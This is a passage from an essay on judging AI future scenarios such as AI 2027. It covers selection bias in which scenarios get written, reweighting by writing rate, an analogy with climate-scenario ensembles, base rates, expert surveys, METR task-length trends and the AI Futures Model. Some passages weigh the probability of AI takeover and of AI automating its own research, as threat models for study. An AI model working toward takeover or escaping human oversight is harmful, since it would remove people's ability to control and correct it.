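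In a final experiment, one question greatly reduced the bias. Before predicting, half the students had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Predictions from the two sides' readers differed by 7.1 votes without this question and by 2.7 with it. On average, the students who answered it expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker. The bias among students who weren't asked therefore probably came more from not thinking about the other side than from underrating it.

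Experience doesn't reliably help readers account for selection. Investment companies tend to advertise their best-performing funds. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. In their experiments, both financial professionals and novices treated the advertised results as typical of the company's funds, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

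In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

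In one round, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. A control group of 38 people saw a 70 in place of each hidden number and answered 109.8 on average. The 74 people who had to work out the hidden numbers answered 119.4 on average, about halfway between the best estimate and the visible average of 130.

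Few people, however, gave an answer between the correct one and the average of the numbers they could see. Across three versions of the experiment, about 60 per cent of participants usually gave one of those two answers. Feedback on earlier rounds made no noticeable difference, but an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half.

*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports the experiment most like reading AI scenarios. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and put them back. It showed the participant every red ball it drew but only about one in ten of the blue ones. With 40 red balls in the urn, a typical participant would have seen 20 red balls and 3 blue, a sample that is 87 per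 cent red.

There were 62 people in each of three groups. One group knew the exact rule, one knew only that some balls were hidden, and one knew neither. All three guesses were equally likely to be right, so people should have guessed "60 red" about a third of the time:

| What participants knew | Share of guesses that were "60 red" |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some balls were hidden | 53.1% |
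| Neither | 56.6% |

The warning that some balls were hidden hardly helped, and it didn't make people less confident. Average confidence was about the same in all three groups and rose from round to round, even as the samples came to contain far too many red balls to fit any of the possible urns.

A reminder worked in Enke's experiment because participants knew the rule and could work out what was missing, whereas participants in this one had no rule to apply, so a warning failed. A reader who has only heard that AI scenarios are skewed is in the same position as the people who got the warning. To correct for the skew, the reader needs at least a rough guess at its size.

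### Dividing by the writing rate

To correct for the selection, a participant in the urn experiment divides the count of each colour by the chance that the computer would show a ball of that colour. If they have seen 20 red balls and 3 blue ones, that gives 20 ÷ 1 = 20 red and 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 blue, so 40 per cent of the balls drawn were red.

A reader can treat scenarios in the same way, with the writing rate in place of the computer's rule. Suppose they have found 20 scenarios. The numbers and rates here are invented:

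| Type of future | Scenarios | Share of count | Writing rate | Count ÷ rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and catastrophic | 14 | 70% | 1 | 14 | 33% |
| Fast and good | 4 | 20% | 0.5 | 8 | 19% |
| Gradual | 2 | 10% | 0.1 | 20 | 48% |
| Total | 20 | 100% | | 42 | 100% |

Only the ratios between the rates matter, so the reader can give the most written-about type a rate of 1 and compare the others with it. To guess the rates, the reader might imagine 100 well-informed people who expect a gradual future, ask how many would write about it at length and find an audience, and then ask the same about 100 who expect a catastrophe.

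The correction turns the rarest type into the most common one, but this result is sensitive to the assumed rates. If the rate for gradual futures is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the shares become 44, 25 and 31 per cent, and catastrophe is again the most common type. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which rate is closer to the truth.

Small counts add to the problem, and they make the corrected share least reliable for the type of scenario that most needs correcting. At a rate of 0.1, each gradual scenario counts as ten. The reader found two, which put the gradual share at 48 per cent. Finding a third would have raised it to 58 per cent, and finding only one would have lowered it to 31.

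The best way to use the method is to try the lowest and highest rates that seem defensible and keep only the conclusions that hold for both. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the reader can conclude that the raw count's figure of 70 per cent for catastrophe is much too high, provided the other rates are about right, but can't tell whether the gradual or the catastrophic type has the larger share.

### Why the corrected shares are not probabilities

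Even if the rates were perfectly accurate, the corrected shares would not be probabilities. The balls all came from the urn that participants were trying to learn about, but scenarios come from authors, who write about a future because it seems likely, important or interesting. At best, the corrected shares describe what authors would have paid attention to if drama and publicity had not influenced them. If authors all share a mistaken belief about how AI works, the corrected shares will reflect it.

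A type with no scenarios also stays at zero whatever writing rate the reader assumes, because zero divided by any rate is zero. In the grid of AI futures, nobody had written a scenario in which a slowdown fails, so that type would get no share. The reader has to set aside a share for the residual category first and divide only the rest among the other types.

Dividing counts by rates also treats each scenario as a separate piece of evidence. In the takeover example, one story raised a belief from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent. Twenty independent stories, each with the same probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, would raise it from 10 per cent to about 25 per cent. If the other nineteen all imitated the first and would have followed it in any case, the belief should stay at 10.5 per cent.

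The main AI scenarios are closer to the second case than the first, because many of their authors have read, advised or inspired one another. One remedy is to count groups of related authors instead of scenarios. Suppose the 14 catastrophic scenarios come from five separate groups, the four good ones from three and the two gradual ones from two. With the original rates, the corrected shares become 16 per cent catastrophic, 19 per cent good and 65 per cent gradual.

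Dismissing agreement between scenarios because one team read the other's work may be an overcorrection. The teams can still have separate reasons for agreeing, and a team that borrows a premise may have checked it first. Their agreement adds little evidence if the later team took over a date or a plot, and more if it started from different data and arrived at a similar date.

### The same problem in climate research

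Climate researchers have worked with large sets of scenarios for decades and have had the same problems. The best-known case is RCP8.5, a pathway with very high greenhouse gas emissions. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that scientists, policymakers and journalists often called it "business as usual", as though the world would follow it unless governments did more. Its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Hausfather and Peters wanted anyone who continued to use the pathway to label it as an unlikely worst case.

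Researchers can have good reasons to study a severe pathway, since large effects are easier to detect and governments want to know how bad things could get. But when hundreds of studies use the same pathway, readers can easily mistake its popularity for evidence that it is likely.

Counting scenarios has also caused problems in climate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, based some of its best-known figures on a database of scenarios that research teams had volunteered. According to *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, from the Norwegian climate research institute CICERO, teams submitted results from more than 50 computer models, but two-thirds of the scenarios came from four of them. Peters and Ida Sognnæs, who work at CICERO, recalculated the figures, leaving out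 one model or study at a time.

One of those figures, the cut in greenhouse gas emissions needed by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, appears in the plan governments agreed at the 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. The median in the database was 43 per cent. Without the model that supplied the most scenarios, it was 50 per cent, because its scenarios cut emissions more slowly in the early years than those from other models. The median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions was 2098, or 2084 without the largest single study. Many of that study's scenarios never reach net zero this century, because its designers set them up that way.

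In 2026 Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, proposed a more systematic correction. The weight of each scenario is:

relevance × quality ÷ similarity to the other scenarios

Relevance is how well a scenario fits the question, and quality includes the accuracy of its figures for past emissions. Similarity gives near-copies less weight. When the researchers weighted 97 scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C by similarity, the median year for net-zero greenhouse gases moved from 2098 to 2088. The median year for net-zero carbon dioxide hardly changed, so the skew had distorted some conclusions much more than others.

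Beath and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on expert judgement, so someone could choose them to suit a preferred story. They also note that reweighting doesn't reveal which scenarios are missing, can make people overconfident in the new figures, and gives more weight to unusual scenarios, including some at the edge of what is realistic. Dividing by a low writing rate has the same effect, because a badly argued gradual scenario would count ten times as much as a carefully argued catastrophic one. A reader who reweights for rarity should therefore also give less weight to badly argued scenarios.

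AI scenarios are much harder to reweight than climate ones. Climate modellers report the same quantities, such as emissions and coal use, so a computer can measure how similar two scenarios are. AI scenario writers seldom report comparable numbers.

An easier check is to leave out one source at a time. Four of the six entries in the grid of AI futures have fast progress. Without the three by the AI Futures Project, only one of the remaining three does. If leaving out one team changes a reader's impression of the field that much, the reader has mostly learned what that team thinks.

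Sognnæs and Peters doubt that readers can learn much from any summary of the database. Teams designed their scenarios to answer different questions, so a median across all of them has no clear meaning. CICERO quotes Sognnæs as saying that it is necessary to go back to the original papers and their assumptions.

### What selection leaves intact

When the available AI scenarios are a skewed selection, the existence of a scenario, or the number of similar ones, is weaker evidence for what it describes. The selection does not affect whether an argument inside a scenario is sound.

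Readers can most safely rely on claims they can check for themselves. Buterin multiplies three factors to estimate how much an epidemic would slow with better defences, so anyone can question each factor and redo the multiplication, whatever his reasons for writing. Similarly, a workable account of how something could happen shows that it is possible, even if the author went looking for the most alarming possibility. But selection does distort a reader's impression of how often it would happen.

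Figures in a scenario can be accurate and still mislead. A scenario may correctly report that an AI system passed five difficult tests but omit ten that it failed. Checking the five results won't reveal the omission, so the reader also has to find out how many tests there were.

Readers can also learn from a filtered argument by comparing its strength with what they expected. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky describes someone listening to a clever advocate hired to argue for one side. The listener should become more confident as the good points keep coming, then lose some of that confidence when the advocate stops, since there are evidently no more. Anyone writing a long takeover scenario has every reason to include their best arguments. If the best one is weaker than the reader expected, that is some evidence against the conclusion, and if it is stronger, that is some evidence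 in favour.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People who know a subject well have usually already heard the strongest points on their own side. When they hear a one-sided case against their view, they have no reason to think someone is hiding more points in their favour, and they still have to answer the arguments they heard. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much more reason to be cautious.

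Selection also doesn't make a story evidence against its own ending. In the takeover example, the story was slightly more probable if takeover was coming than if it wasn't, so the reader's belief in takeover rose a little. Someone who cuts their estimate from 10 per cent to 3 because "people always write doom stories" is treating weak evidence for takeover as strong evidence against it, and is no more justified than someone who raises their estimate to 20 after reading several of these stories.

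A reader can catch this mistake by imagining the same argument in an essay by someone who expects AI to stall. If it would persuade them there, they are judging the genre and should reconsider the argument.

### Preparing for a future without thinking it likely

Some people will object that severe scenarios should get the most attention, because an irreversible disaster matters more than a mild disappointment. They may be right. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose scenarios partly for their consequences, and add that plans for hard cases are often useful in easier ones.

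How much attention a future deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much preparation would help. Suppose a severe future has a 5 per cent chance and would do 1,000 units of damage, of which preparation could prevent 100. The expected benefit of preparing is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. A mild future has a 50 per cent chance and would do 20 units of damage, of which preparation could prevent 4. The expected benefit is then 0.5 × 4 = 2 units. If the two preparations cost the same, preparing for the severe future should come first, even though it is only a tenth as likely.

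A reader who raises the 5 per cent to 25 per cent because the future is so important counts its severity twice, and the expected benefit rises from 5 units to 25. They may then use the inflated probability in decisions that depend mainly on what is likely, such as whether to begin ten years of medical training.

Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, deciding that preparing for a takeover is a waste of money because they now think one is less likely. If the corrections in this section lower a reader's estimate of a takeover from 20 per cent to 8, the damage figures above would still make preparation worth 8 units, four times as much as for the mild future.

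## Base rates, expert surveys and forecasting models

Correcting for selection improves an estimate based on a scenario, but a reader can also build a second estimate without the scenario. They start from how often comparable events have happened, add what expert surveys and forecasting models suggest, and only then adjust for whatever is particular to AI. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one needs more work.

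### Choosing what to compare AI with

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2030, a leading AI company will have AI so good at research that the company no longer needs human researchers. The rapid progress in *AI 2027* depends on such AI. As of December 2026, about four years remain.

One reference class is the years people have already spent trying. Researchers have worked on AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so they have had about 70 years without automating their own jobs. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for the chance of something that has never happened, turns that record into a probability. After n attempts without success, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is:

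m ÷ (n + m + 1)

With 70 past years and four to come, the answer is 4 ÷ 75, or about 5 per cent. But someone could argue that the serious attempt began only in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That would make the record 14 years long and the answer 4 ÷ 19, or 21 per cent.

Years may also be the wrong unit, because companies put far more into AI research now than anyone did in 1970. Suppose, for illustration, that effort has always doubled every year and continues to do so. All past effort then equals about two years' worth at the 2026 level, and the next four years will add 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 years' worth. Applied to effort instead of years, the same rule gives 30 ÷ 33, or 91 per cent.

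Other reference classes come from outside the history of the field. Automation has rarely taken over a whole occupation quickly. Lift operators, for instance, kept their jobs for decades after automatic lifts appeared. AI benchmarks suggest faster change. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

| Reference class | Basis for the figure | Chance by end of 2030 |
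|---|---|---|
| Occupations that machines took over completely within four years | A guess, from very few cases | 1% |
| Years of AI research since 1956 | 4 ÷ 75 | 5% |
| Years of AI research since 2012 | 4 ÷ 19 | 21% |
| Leading AI benchmarks | A guess, from "often within two years" | 70% |
| Research effort, if it doubles yearly | 30 ÷ 33 | 91% |

Some reference classes fit better than others, though no calculation can pick the right one. Occupations survive partly because employers and customers are slow to change, which would matter less inside an AI company that wants to automate its own laboratory. Benchmarks consist of tasks that are already defined and can be scored, while much of research is neither defined in advance nor possible to score. The effort calculation does not account for the possibility that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. A reader who gave most weight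 to the middle of the table might start at 20 per cent. The whole range still matters, because a reader who considers only one class will feel far more certain than the evidence allows.

### A test with real forecasters

The best evidence that this way of thinking helps comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2013. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues ran experiments within the tournament, which they describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). Volunteers estimated the probability of 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could revise their estimates until each question closed.

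In the first year the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, which combined three training conditions with three ways of working. People worked alone, worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. Some had no training. Others had *scenario training*, which taught them to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The rest had *probability training*, which taught them to look for reference classes, average estimates from models, polls and experts, extend trends, and watch for overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes.

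Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. For each possible outcome, it takes the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and adds up the squares. If someone gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

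These were the first-year averages, by when in the life of a question people made the forecast:

| Training | Alone: first week | Alone: middle two weeks | Alone: last week | Team: first week | Team: middle two weeks | Team: last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

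Overall, probability training beat scenario training, and scenario training beat no training, both by statistically significant margins. Probability training beat no training again in the second year, even though some of the "untrained" group had taken the scenario course the year before.

The gains were modest. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave 53 per cent to the outcome that occurred would score 0.44, and one who always gave it about 55 per cent would score 0.40. Talent and teamwork mattered more. In the second year the researchers put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom they called *superforecasters*, into elite teams. These teams scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last.

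It is reassuring that scenario training worked, because it resembles the search for futures nobody has written about. Tetlock's experts had become less accurate after exploring many futures for Canada, but nobody had taught them to make their probabilities add up to no more than 100 per cent. The probability course taught several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from reference classes. The questions also stayed open for an average of 102 days. Forecasters have many precedents for judging whether a prime minister will stay in office through the winter, but almost none for machines that automate research.

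### Surveys of experts

The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap makes sense because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, full automation requires employers to use the machines as well as developers to build them. But it is hard to believe that the same respondents, thinking carefully, would expect employers to take two generations to adopt machines that are better and cheaper than every worker. Even for a single milestone, the wording of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

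The published curves also depend on choices analysts make after the survey. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then choose how to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. If one researcher gives a milestone a 90 per cent chance by 2035 and another gives it 10 per cent, averaging produces a 50 per cent chance, which neither of them believes.

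Such answers can quickly become outdated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a newer survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years earlier than the median estimate, though formal validation could take several years.

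The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, puts new questions every month to a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI. Its demanding definition required an AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

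Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups thought 80 per cent likely. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 on that condition, so their overall chance was about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent. Their overall chance was 40 per cent by 2050 and, if it rose steadily between the dates they gave, reached 50 per cent in roughly 2057. Someone who quotes "2050" as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not has ignored the condition and given a date about seven years too early.

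The institute also asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, so that the question could be settled. Similar wording led to an error in an early report from the panel, which put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 23 per cent. A comment under the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, records the later correction that the average expert had expected 23 per cent of panelists to say progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure progress would be slow, but who expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25. Before the correction, others had repeated the original version, including the blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

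A median can also hide much disagreement. Wladawsky-Berger notes that the panel's most optimistic quarter gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the most sceptical quarter gave 30 per cent.

Survey results depend on who answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then, against 5 per cent of American workers. Anthropic's employees see new models before the public does and know what their own work involves, so their answers deserve some weight. But they also chose to join a company whose founders expected fast progress,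 and many of them would profit from it. Even if they are right, AI that can do 80 per cent of their work may still be unable to do the rest.

### Markets, computing power and task length

Prediction markets and forecasting sites combine the guesses of people who have money or reputation at stake. Compute-based models use trends in processing power and investment to estimate when developers will have enough computing power for AGI. In a review drafted mostly by language models and checked by RAND staff, Sarma and colleagues report that both kinds of estimate now centre on the 2030s. They think hardware trends have real predictive value because these trends follow from the economics of chip-making. But a compute-based model also has to assume how much computing power AGI would need, which nobody can work out from hardware trends.

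Almost no long-range AI question on prediction markets has closed, so nobody knows how accurate the crowd is at this range. Its forecasts have also been unstable. Those tied to the AGI definitions on Metaculus, a popular forecasting site, fell from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues find some reassurance in surveys, markets and forecasting models all moving in the same direction. That reassurance should be limited, because people who answer surveys and trade in markets read about the models and watch the same AI products.

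METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, supplies the trend many of these forecasters follow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's version of the time horizon, which uses a 50 per cent success rate. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

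The trend has sped up as well as continued. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A reader who extends the line therefore has to choose a doubling time, and also decide how long a task AI must complete before it could replace researchers. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026:

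| Task length needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

Three of the four dates fall before the end of 2030, but all four depend on the assumption that long tasks of the kind METR can score are a good stand-in for research. Researchers also have to decide what is worth trying, and METR found models much weaker at that sort of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that fails at half of its year-long projects would still need someone to identify the failures.

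The measurements have become rough. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original prediction, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the January forecast or the March reassessment was more accurate.

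### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public model of AI research automation comes from the AI Futures Project. The model first estimates the *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that developers need for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then simulates a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Later milestones include a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is close to the question about 2030. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it.

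Its original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how far away the Automated Coder was. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, from completing three-year tasks with 80 per cent reliability to completing one-year tasks, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that one judgement makes his date about six months earlier, which is over a third of the change in his median.

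By August the team was openly unhappy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the threshold, based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method tracks the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo assumed that the gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. If AI doubles engineers' speed in August 2026, the gain is 1, and reaching 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

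The answer depends heavily on the starting value, for which the evidence conflicts:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study of developers | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

Both measurements have selection problems. METR thought its study's result was too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo thought Anthropic's staff probably overestimated how much AI helped them.

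The team found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. It is only mildly encouraging, since the same three people chose the settings for each method. They also disagreed a good deal about the overall forecast, which assumed that developers would go as fast as technically possible:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
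| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later, new evidence contradicted the model. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

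From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The whole team now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's new date for this milestone was more than two years earlier than the one he had given in August for an easier milestone.

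The team reached the new date partly by keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The median among those runs was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But this filtering relies on a small and unusual group of runs from a model that had just failed, and the team could not say with any confidence why.

The 1.7 is also much less certain than the revised dates might suggest. Taking 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, close to the team's figure. But METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The same arithmetic gives a range of 1.08 to 2.52, with 1.32 for all developers together. Outsiders can't easily check which figure is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment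 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

One way to weigh the surprise is to treat METR's result as noisy evidence. Suppose the result was five times as likely if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. Someone who trusted the August model would start at odds of 4 to 96 for the larger speed-up and end at 20 to 96, a probability of 17 per cent. The team went much further, which is reasonable if they trusted METR's measurement more than their own model. In that case, their forecast for 2027 depends heavily on a single estimate from one company.

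The same people produced this forecast and *AI 2027*, so it shouldn't count as outside support for the scenario. The wider circle of people involved is also small. Nikola Jurkovic, who helped forecast the scenario's dates in 2025, is a co-author of METR's November update. Still, the model has been more than a defence of the scenario, since for months it gave dates well after 2027. If METR's figures are right, the progress it forecast was too slow.

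### When the careful estimate is too slow

Base rates and surveys, which readers often use to calm themselves after an alarming scenario, have mostly erred toward reassurance about recent AI progress. Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

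Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The actual scores were 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

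Something similar happened to the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey while it was still open. The median expert predicted that AI's 80 per cent time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR announced that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than ten months even at the slower historical rate. The superforecasters' median was 2028, so they did not predict the slowest progress on every question.

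Superforecasters were the best in the IARPA tournament by a wide margin, but their habits suit a world where most things carry on roughly as before. AI was changing faster than its past suggested, and they underestimated its progress. Todd admits to making the same error by placing forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. A base rate from a slower period will keep producing forecasts that are too slow until somebody updates it.

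Todd's evidence has limits. The results support a view Todd had already argued for in early 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, although the article includes several of Todd's own bad misses. Many of the forecasts also concern closely related abilities. Mathematics scores, coding scores and time horizons probably all rose for the same reasons, so counting each as a separate surprise overstates the evidence. And forecasts that underestimated progress for 18 months won't necessarily underestimate it over the next four years.

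Most people, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

### From what AI can do to what it changes

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered an explanation for that pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. Hospitals have to change how they work, courts have to decide who is liable, and companies have to learn which tasks they can safely hand over. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

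METR's results fit the second claim, and Kapoor told reporters that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was unsurprising, according to Newsroom America. The first claim has mixed support. GDP and employment have changed little. But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, so many customers have found uses for AI without waiting for their institutions to reform.

The argument also applies less to some questions than to others. An AI company that wants to automate its own research can reorganise a laboratory in weeks, without permission from a hospital or court. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume it would lead to superintelligence. Institutions matter far more in the earlier example about office jobs, where three of the five premises concerned regulators, employers and demand. A reader who raises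 their estimate of the chance that AI automates research should therefore raise their estimate for mass unemployment by much less.

### Combining the estimates

The reader can now turn each source into a rough probability for the question about 2030. The institute's panel gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so 5 per cent by 2030 seems fair. If markets and compute-based models centre on the 2030s, perhaps a quarter of their probability falls before 2031. METR's trend, if it continues, reaches tasks that take a person a working year by 2030, but it is weak evidence about judgement, so the reader gives it 50 per cent. The AI Futures team expects automation in 2027, and the reader allows for some delay.

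| Source | First reading | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reference classes | 20% | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 5% | 15% |
| Markets and compute-based models | 25% | 25% |
| METR's trend | 50% | 50% |
| AI Futures Model | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 36% | 34% |

The panel's figure goes up because it has expected AI abilities to arrive later than they did, and because its definition of AGI requires more than automated research. The AI Futures forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If the reader puts the chance of a slowdown lasting past 2030 at 25 per cent, the forecast's figure falls from 80 per cent to 60.

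The average still counts some evidence twice, because the AI Futures Model uses METR's data. Treating the two as one source at 55 per cent lowers the average to 29 per cent. Leaving out that combined source lowers it to 20, and leaving out the panel instead raises it to 33. Other readers would choose different figures, but they would find it quite hard to get an average below 10 per cent or above 60.

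Someone who estimates 70 per cent after reading *AI 2027* would need good reasons for the extra 40 points, such as first-hand knowledge of how much research AI already does. To defend an estimate of 2 per cent, a reader would need to explain why all five sources are too high, including a panel whose forecasts have so far mostly been too low.

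## Comparing a scenario with what has happened since

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so by December 2026 readers can check its first twenty months against events. Much of what it described for that period has happened. Whether that makes the rest of the scenario more likely depends on what people with quite different expectations predicted for the same months.

### Shared and distinctive predictions

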